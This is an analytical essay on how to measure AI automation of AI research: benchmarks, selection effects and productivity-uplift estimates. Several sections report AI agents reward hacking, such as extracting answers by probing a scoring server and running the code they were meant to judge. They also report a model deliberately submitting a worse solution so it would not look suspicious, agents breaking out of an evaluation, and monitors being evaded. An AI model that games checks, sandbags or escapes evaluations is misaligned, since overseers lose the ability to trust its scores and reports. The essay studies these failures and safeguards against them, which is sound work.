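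Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks. This complicates the shadow evaluations' finding that agents can do all the engineering, though the two are compatible if "engineering" means getting experiments to run. Making a new training method work takes more than that, because the first attempts usually fail and the researcher has to find out why. Fable 5.1 gave up early, which looks much like what the data-shift agent did, except that Fable 5.1's idea was known to work.

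InnovationEval is limited because it covers only one innovation, which was successful. Most ideas for training methods fail, so many good researchers would also fall short of SDPO with the same budget. Fable 5's result may also understate what the underlying model can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

### METR's November update

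In METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons alongside results from tests of judgment. Time horizons are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

#### Longer tasks, and how far to trust the horizons

METR needed longer tasks because its old ones could barely distinguish the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says she predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about 5 for the model released two and a half months earlier. Opus 4.6 passed so many of the tasks that few were left to find its limit, and METR had often guessed how long the longest ones would take a person.

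Longer tasks help with the first problem but can make the second worse, since few people will spend weeks on a test task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, depending on how much people differ in speed. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

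The doubling time is much more reliable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

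#### Tasks that need a judge

The update's tests of judgment include the evaluation-design task, in which METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America reports that in another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are closer to a scientist's work than most coding tests are. Research on evaluations is part of AI development, and researchers often have to judge whether an argument holds before any experiment can settle it.

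METR's staff are unusually relevant graders for the evaluation-design task, because they would use a good design. But a model's failure is hard to interpret, since the staff know which evaluations METR has already tried and what it still needs, and the model may not. A capable new employee might also fail at first for lack of this context. A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs improve a lot, so scoring each design on a scale would track progress better.

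Philosophical arguments require little knowledge of METR, but skill at scoring them may not carry over to judging an ambiguous experiment. A closer test would be to show a model the results of real experiments, some of them misleading, and ask which conclusions they support. Researchers could check the answers against larger experiments that a lab has already run.

METR had found a similar contrast in September, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. The evidence for the improvement came mainly from a task that involved training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, along with information from Anthropic, so METR had stronger evidence for its view of the model's engineering than for its view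 of full automation.

### Measuring taste by the computing power it saves

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published in October, gives a more favourable picture of models' judgment. It tests whether a model can design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The model acts as the researcher, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments and reports the results, so a model can't score higher by being a better programmer.

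Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight unpublished tasks and took the best expert attempt on each as the human baseline. The measure is how much computing power the model needs for its experiments to reach the experts' score:

multiplier = computing power the expert needed / computing power the model needed

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning that if an expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would need about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably has a lead, but its size is uncertain. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

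The leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every fifteen months. Both can be true if scores rise slowly with more experiments. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds five points, and an expert ends with 60. A model that is always five points ahead ends with only 65, but it needed half the computing power to reach 60. The multiplier is more useful to a lab that is short of chips, while the final score is more useful to one that wants to know whether models find solutions that people would not have found at all.

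This result makes it hard to claim that models simply lack research taste. But TasteVal tests only part of taste, because the research problem is fixed and has a score. Sherburn's own definition of taste also includes picking interesting problems. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had a fixed question, but they had to decide what would count as a good answer, and they did worst at that. Opus 5.5 may be much better at this than Opus 4.8, or it may only be better at choosing experiments when it has a score to guide it. A shadow evaluation with Opus 5.5 would help settle this.

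### Cost, cases, contamination and bias

| Method | Cost | Cases so far | Contamination | Grader bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | Cheap for developers, costly for reviewers | Three papers by The AI Scientist v2, one by Zochi | Low if the question is new | Reviewers don't know that an AI wrote the paper, but their decisions are noisy |
| Shadow evaluation | $3,000 of model credits per run, GPU time and days of expert work | Two questions, one of them repeated | Low until the original paper appears | Graders know that an AI wrote the paper and have their own answer |
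| InnovationEval | 3,000 GPU-hours per model, plus checking by hand | One training method | High for models trained after the paper came out | Small, but people decide which gains count |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Hours of METR staff time | One kind of task | Low, since there is no set answer | Graders judge by what METR needs |
| TasteVal | Up to 40 GPU-hours per run, plus the 24 experts | Eight tasks | Low while the tasks stay secret | Small, since the scores decide |

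Of the resources these tests need, expert time is the hardest to reduce. Model credits get cheaper, but a shadow evaluation still needs someone who knows the question deeply and can spare days to grade the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan say the team also spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs.

The small number of cases is therefore a lasting problem. If an agent had a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better on each paper, as the collaborators predicted, it would still fail on both papers 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). So the two rejections are weak evidence of how often such an agent would succeed. The logs are stronger evidence, because the same mistakes appear across different questions and models.

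AI graders could make these tests much cheaper, and if they were reliable, a lab could even train agents against their verdicts. The shadow evaluations don't establish that they are reliable. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts found, but both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. To test an AI grader properly, a lab would have to mix in papers that experts had accepted and see whether the grader could pick them out.

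Contamination limits how long a test lasts. InnovationEval's first task was no longer valid for the newest models by the time Epoch AI published its results. AI companies are better placed than outsiders to deal with this because they regularly complete research that they never publish. Each finished project could become a shadow evaluation, and the team that did the work could grade the model's attempt or explain the answer to a colleague who grades blind. The company would have to keep the project's code and documents out of the model's training data and out of the agent's reach. Outsiders could not easily check the results, so a company that wanted to convince them would need an independent group to choose the projects.

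### Results that may be out of date

All of these tests ran in 2025 or 2026, but some used models that are now old. The AI Scientist's workshop paper is from early 2025 and provides almost no evidence about current systems. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and InnovationEval's main comparison used Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger models.

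The failures that newer models are most likely to have overcome are mismanaging time and money and not following instructions. Developers can train models directly to avoid these failures, and a scaffold can remind an agent of its deadline or reject a paper that is too long. In trial runs, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers when its reasoning was turned off. TasteVal suggests that newer models have also become better at designing and interpreting experiments, at least when the problem comes with a score.

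There is less reason to think models have learned to recognise a dead end or to choose a question worth answering. METR found the gap between coding and judgment as recently as November, and in the same month even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on FrontierML, where agents must devise their own measures of progress. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat InnovationEval, which will require a new paper to test invention in the latest models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more shadow evaluations with Opus 5, Fable 5 and a larger set of papers, though both models already have successors.

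## What happens when models are optimised against the tests

A test of research tasks can be accurate when a lab first runs it and misleading a year later, even if the tasks stay the same, because the lab may have started to use the scores differently. A lab can use scores to measure a finished model, to choose among models or scaffolds, or to train a model to score higher.

Suppose a test asks agents to speed up training code, and the timer has a flaw that an agent finds by chance in one attempt out of 1,000. A lab that measures a finished model with ten runs has only a 1% chance of hitting the flaw, so the average score is almost certainly fair. A lab that makes 1,000 attempts and keeps the best has a 63% chance of hitting it, and will then probably choose the attempt that exploited it. Training is riskier than picking the best attempt because it changes the model. Once the model has found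 the flaw, training strengthens whatever led to the high score, so the model exploits the flaw more often.

### The best of ten useless methods

Picking the version that scores best can mislead a lab even if the test has no flaws and no agent cheats. A lab might test ten versions of a filter for training text, none of which makes any difference. If each version's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, then on average a version picked at random will show no gain, but the highest-scoring of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than no filter.

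| Useless methods tried | Expected lead of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

The remedy is to run the winner again and count only the new score, which on average will show no gain. The models in InnovationEval instead repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best result.

Real methods usually differ in quality, so picking the top scorer tends to pick a better-than-average method. If the true differences also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer of ten will look about 2.2 points better than average, and about half of that lead will be real. The lab has probably made a good choice, but the lead will probably shrink to about 1.1 points when the method is tested again.

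### Nine agents and one metric

Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, in which agents closed 97% of a gap that people had closed by 23%, is a good example of how far agents can push a research metric. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call the metric "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong one, and the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. With a teacher score of 60%, a ceiling of 80% and a student score of 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

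Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days on predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Each had its own sandbox, and they shared their findings on a forum. They had no access to the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a remote server for scoring as often as they liked. The human result came from two researchers who had only tuned four existing methods, so people who tried to invent new ones might have done better.

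Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code. These figures are better evidence than the original 0.97, because the agents had not used scores on these subjects to choose the methods.

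A trial in Anthropic's production training was less successful. One method improved a version of Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which is within the noise. This is only weak evidence that the methods fail at scale, since the team tried just one, with a simple way of extracting the model's preferences. The shorter account calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tried at that scale.

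#### How the agents cheated

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The agents did this in several ways:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. It had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher.
- In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right.
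- Some trained the same method with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next generation.
- Some extracted correct answers from the server. They changed one prediction, submitted everything again and checked whether the score rose.

The last trick reveals one answer per submission, so an agent with unlimited submissions could in principle learn every answer in the test. The agents used it on the five examples they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped these hacks only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, they rationed their submissions and still cheated.

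Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the tests resistant to such tricks, but they predicted none of these, and the agents found new ones after each repair. In mathematics and coding, the same shortcuts worked on harder test questions that the agents had not seen, so those questions didn't expose the shortcuts. The team used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game, and disqualified the hacks it detected.

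### Several benchmarks, and one the agents don't know about

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents a target that was harder to game. The agents had to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, they optimised three to five benchmarks at once, and failing to improve any one of them reduced the combined score to zero. A monitor read the agents' code before each training run. The agents didn't know that another benchmark existed, and the final check was Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations.

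For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest score also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour on deception, while the best human idea closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers who supplied ideas could not revise them after seeing results, and because the agents' figure, which Chen and colleagues call "biased upwards", is the best of about 150 methods. If all 150 had been equally good, the best would still have scored about 2.6 standard deviations above average by luck. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each, so luck might add ten points or more, but it can't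 plausibly explain a difference of 65.

All ten winning methods also made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The rules allowed this because Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. This could happen without any agent intending it, because the winner among 150 methods is likely to be one that sacrifices something the score doesn't measure.

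A second monitor, which read the agents' full records afterwards, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had simply rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One such rerun reached the top three for its behaviour, but no cheating attempt won. The true number of cheating methods may be higher, since the monitor can miss some.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the model's Petri score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The 65% is less trustworthy than the Petri results from the main study, because the agent was optimising for Petri here, while the main study used it only as a final check.

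Chen and colleagues could run these experiments because benchmarks already existed for all ten behaviours. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that most AI safety research has no such metrics, whereas capabilities research has plenty. If so, labs that optimise against tests will speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

### Agents that rewrite research agents

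Labs can also use selection to improve the research agents themselves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that does this in two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code on a fixed budget, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold, and the system keeps the rewrite if the new agent scores better on hidden data. The research agent never sees this hidden score. The models stay the same throughout.

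In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. With so many attempts, some of the rise could be luck. A rewrite that wins by chance also makes later improvements harder to detect, because it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite and real improvements then have to beat its inflated score.

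Weco therefore compared the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection: programming contests, Kaggle competitions, FML-bench and a weather-forecasting task. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four, so most of the improvement is probably real. However, an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four, so the later gains in the hidden score may have been partly luck or specific to the selection tasks.

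AIDE² also seems to have reduced reward hacking, although nothing in the loop rewarded this directly. Weco had the agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, then put these programs into real training code to see whether the speedup survived. By this measure, the original agent hacked in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%. The difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but not certain. The engineers' agent hacked in 39%, only three cases more than the final agent. One likely reason is that tricks that raise only the public score don't help on the hidden data.

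One accepted rewrite changed the evaluation. On one task, the scoring program discarded every test case as soon as one failed, and the agent patched it so that the others still counted. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the hidden score without making the agent a better researcher, and a less benign patch could have done the same.

Weco also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, which would allow progress to compound. It used the version from step 47 to run the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. After 50 steps, the average scores over three runs each were 0.780 and 0.782, too close to distinguish the two agents, so there is no evidence yet of compounding.

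### Predicting which experiment will work

When each candidate takes hours or days of GPU time to run, one alternative is to predict the scores. Foster and colleagues choose an agent's next experiment using "research preference models", which compare two untested solutions and predict which will lead to the better result. Despite the name, these are ordinary language models with a detailed prompt and no special training for this job.

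Given 1,000 pairs of solutions from old runs, single models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Combining three models raised this to 69%. Models that could first run a pilot experiment reached 79% with five minutes and 84% with four hours. Real accuracy is probably somewhat lower, because Foster and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores. Even so, an agent with such a predictor needed about 15 hours to match what it achieved in 24 without one.

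A wrong prediction does little harm in this system, because the agent then runs the chosen experiment and gets a real score. It would do more harm if a lab used the predictions as a training signal. The model would then learn to write proposals that the predictor chooses, and about a third of the predictor's choices are wrong.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Training on scores can teach a model to do good research, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Models that learned either one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good research, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

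In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. The documents taught one copy that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to its supervisor.

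A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. Later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more often in harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though the strength of this trend varied between tests.

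o3 is an old model, and these were not the versions that OpenAI released, so the result is poor evidence of how current products behave. There is also one failed replication. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a small project, but it suggests that such training doesn't always make models side with the grader. Perhaps o3 had much more of it.

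Recent theoretical work tries to explain when this happens. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simple form, where training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose a model tries to guess what the grader wants in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts get an average reward of 0.8 and the others 0.5, so the overall average is 0.53. The covariance between this trait and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, so in one round the trait's frequency rises by 0.027 / 0.53, or about 5 percentage points, to 15%. After ten rounds it reaches 92%. The trait can spread without causing the difference in reward, as long as it appears in some attempts and those attempts get higher rewards on average.

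Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to hypothesise that more diverse training is one such pressure, making a model more likely to start seeking reward. If a lab spreads 1,000 attempts over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in about ten attempts, while guessing what the grader will score highly can do so in all 1,000.

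This hypothesis poses a problem for labs, because varied tasks are also the usual way to stop models from learning the quirks of a single test. The o3 results don't test the hypothesis, since they come from one training run. To test it directly, researchers would train copies of a model on more and less varied sets of tasks and compare how strongly each copy favours what its grader rewards.

An automation model's high scores may depend on its belief that a grader is watching. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model got hold of the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation, apparently to learn how it was scored.

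### Safeguards and their costs

Hidden tasks are the simplest protection, but developers can't study a model's failures on them without revealing the tasks. They also become less reliable with use, because each time a lab chooses between models by their hidden scores, it slightly favours models that were lucky on those tasks. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to decide which methods to test further, so they treated Petri as the real test. A lab therefore needs at least two hidden sets, one for regular selection and one that it uses rarely. Neither set will expose a shortcut that also works on the hidden tasks.

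Fresh tasks deal with contamination and with tests becoming less informative through repeated use. Each new set takes expert time, and evaluators must also run older models on it to keep the scores comparable. Fresh tasks are less useful against a general habit of pleasing graders, because the model can apply that habit to any task that seems to have a grader.

Adding a second grader at least doubles the cost of grading, and someone has to settle the disagreements. If two graders each miss 10% of hacks independently, both will miss only 1%. But two graders built on the same language model may miss the same hacks, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

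Graders are also less reliable once their verdicts become part of training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. They propose confining what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then removing that set after training. The method also prevented some hacks that the monitor had missed, but they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors. A lab can instead keep one grader out of training altogether, but it then has to resist training away whatever that grader finds.

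Reading transcripts can reveal cheating that scores don't show, such as the reruns in Chen and colleagues' study. People can't read every transcript, though. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated researchers would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time readers could read about 100 million words. A random sample is enough to find a common problem. If 2.4% of runs involve cheating, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a random sample of 100 transcripts has a 91% chance of including at least one case. To check that a particular result was achieved without cheating, a lab should read the much smaller set of transcripts behind the winning method. Even careful readers will miss some cases. Højmark and colleagues report that in around 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of reasoning about a grader, although the model never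 mentioned one.

Repeating a result at larger scale is the strongest safeguard, because a trick that exploits a timer or a small dataset is unlikely to improve a large model as well. It also takes the most computing power. If 150 methods each take half a GPU-hour to test, the whole search takes 75 GPU-hours. Repeating every method with 100 times the computing power would take 7,500 GPU-hours, but repeating only the best three would take 150. It is therefore sensible to test every method at small scale and repeat only the best few at larger scale, although this will discard methods that work only at large scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they lost some methods this way, because approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might succeed on more capable ones.

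## Checking whether test scores predict faster research

A lab tests an automation model because it wants faster research, so it eventually has to check whether higher scores lead to faster research. There is little direct evidence on this so far. IFP, a think tank in Washington, concluded in August 2026 that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that people understand much less about how far automation will speed up AI progress.

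### From a score to a faster lab

A high score means faster research only if the model succeeds at real tasks as well as test tasks, its successes save researchers time, and the saved time makes the lab's models improve faster.

Suppose a model passes 80% of a lab's tests, and the tests represent tasks that fill 24 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week. In real work, reviewers accept only half of what the model produces, so it saves 12 hours, but the researcher spends 4 hours writing instructions and checking results. The week's work now takes 32 hours, so the researcher gets 1.25 times as much done. The lab speeds up by less than that, because it still has to wait for chips to run its experiments.

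The drop from 80% to half is plausible. METR (2025) ran an agent on a few real tasks from open-source projects and found that its code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. Reviewers look for problems that nobody thought to write a test for, and they also consider whether other people will be able to read and maintain the code. That agent is long out of date, but when Epoch AI gave the best models its staff's tasks this November, they still fell short of the standard for employees.

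Even accepted work may save no time if checking it takes too long or nobody needed it. And a faster researcher doesn't help a lab much if the next step is a three-week training run.

### How the slow parts limit the whole

Suppose a share s of the work goes k times faster and the rest goes at its old speed. Work that used to take one week now takes (1 − s) + s/k weeks, so the overall speed-up is

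1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If half the work goes 8 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625) = 1.78. If that half took no time at all, the overall speedup would still be only 2, because the other half would take as long as before.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* is named after it, and its writer expects automation to take longer than the scenario's authors do.

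Under the formula, a much better score on a coding test can mean only slightly faster research. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work, and a new model codes 80 times faster than a person, where the old one was 8 times faster. The new model is ten times as good on a speed test, but the overall speed-up rises only from 1.78 to 1.98, a gain of 11%. A model that still codes 8 times faster than a person but can also do half of the remaining work at that speed would raise the overall speed-up to 2.91.

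The formula assumes that people keep doing the same things in the same proportions, but researchers write more code when it becomes easy to write.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. That is a rise in output, whereas k in the formula is how many times faster coding goes, so setting k = 8 would not show that each researcher got 1.78 times as much done. If coding went 8 times faster and each project needed the same mix of code and other work as before, researchers would finish 1.78 times as many projects and so merge only 1.78 times as much code.

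Output also depends on how long people spend coding. Suppose a researcher used to write 2,000 lines a week in 20 hours of coding and now merges 16,000 lines a week. Coding is 8 times as fast if the researcher still spends 20 hours a week on it, 16 times as fast if it now takes 10 hours, and less than 5 times as fast if it takes 35 hours.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in a July 2026 note what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, meaning how much more useful research one person gets done. The note is Kwa's own view, and some colleagues disagree with it. Its basic estimate uses the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula for a product that needs two inputs:

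Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of researchers' time spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI speeds up only coding. Eight times as much code then produces 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much research. Each further doubling of the code adds 41% to research output, so a researcher has to write more and more code for the same proportional gain.

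Like the bottleneck formula, the Leontief model assumes that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, they could at most double that work by spending all their time on it, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code is impossible in this model unless much of the new code is padding or serves no purpose.

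Kwa also tries models in which code can replace other work to varying degrees. A number σ, the elasticity of substitution, expresses how easily it can do so. It is 0 in the Leontief model and 1 in Cobb-Douglas. For each value, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become, and how researchers must now divide their time, for code output to rise eightfold:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
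|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move out of coding, so only an enormous speed-up could still produce eight times the code, and that frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all week, and a modest speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly because of the number eight. For a code increase of M, the effect of σ on the uplift is roughly proportional to

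−ln M + (ln M)²/2

which is zero when M = e², or about 7.4.

But the estimate is much more sensitive to β. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and says that a thorough analysis should vary it. A lab that had recorded how its researchers spent their hours could measure β instead of guessing.

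#### How much of the code is useful

Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Agents may write more lines for the same result. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as a rough central value, which lowers the estimated increase in useful code from 8 times to 4.4 times. If AI also speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the researcher uplift falls to about 2 times.

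Some of the new code may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method as a single sanity check. Similarly, a commenter on Kwa's note says their team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

After weighing these problems, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The lab would speed up by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the lab's speed-up equals the researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. An uplift of 2.5 then makes the lab about 1.66 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

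### Measuring uplift directly

The most reliable way to find out whether AI speeds people up is to randomly choose which tasks they may use it for. METR did this with open-source developers in early 2025. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. METR called it a snapshot of AI's abilities at the time, in one setting, and Kwa attributes the misjudgment partly to developers' inexperience with the tools. It is still a good reason to be suspicious of people's estimates of their own speed.

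METR (2026) returned to the question in February with newer data. According to Kwa, a proper randomised trial was no longer possible because AI helped so much that developers preferred to use it. METR could still collect data from people willing to take part, but those people, and the tasks they agree to do without AI, may not be typical.

To see how large this selection effect can be, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then saves 25 of 100 hours, or 25%. But the developer doesn't want to risk having to do those five by hand, so they keep three of them out of the trial. In the remaining seven tasks, AI saves only 10 of 70 hours, or 14%. Randomly assigning those seven doesn't correct for the missing three, so the trial makes AI look less useful than it is.

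#### Asking people instead

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. Surveys must still separate speed from value, as METR's survey of May 2026 did. Suppose an agent helps a researcher build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is a 20-fold speed-up. But without AI, the researcher would have done something more important than build the dashboard. If the dashboard is worth only as much as two hours of the researcher's usual work, the agent has doubled the value of that hour.

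A wide range of engineers and researchers in METR's survey reported an uplift of around 2. Anthropic's staff reported a median of 4 in March 2026. They probably do use AI better than most people, but differences in question wording could easily account for part of the gap. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

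### What OpenAI's 3.1 workdays mean

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for fewer hours than its people worked. This ratio measures how much the organisation uses agents, but not how much they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, added up over agents that often run in parallel. If a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps one answer, the running time of all four counts.

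OpenAI's success rates are closer to what a lab needs to know. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine, which probably excludes a lot of open-ended research.

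People also had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents have taken over most of the work if each intervention takes a minute, but much less if each takes two hours. A lab can't distinguish these cases by counting interventions, so it should also record how long each one takes.

Other signs suggest that the agents do save time. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests have moved to. Each avoided request also saves time for whoever would have answered it. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so agents can't be the only cause.

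OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it expects the overall pace to rise less than these figures do because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures measures whether a lab's models are improving faster. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes donations, and the companies it evaluates don't pay it but give it free use of their models.

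METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic has never released. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try those models. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

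#### The estimate and its uncertainty

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR found that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

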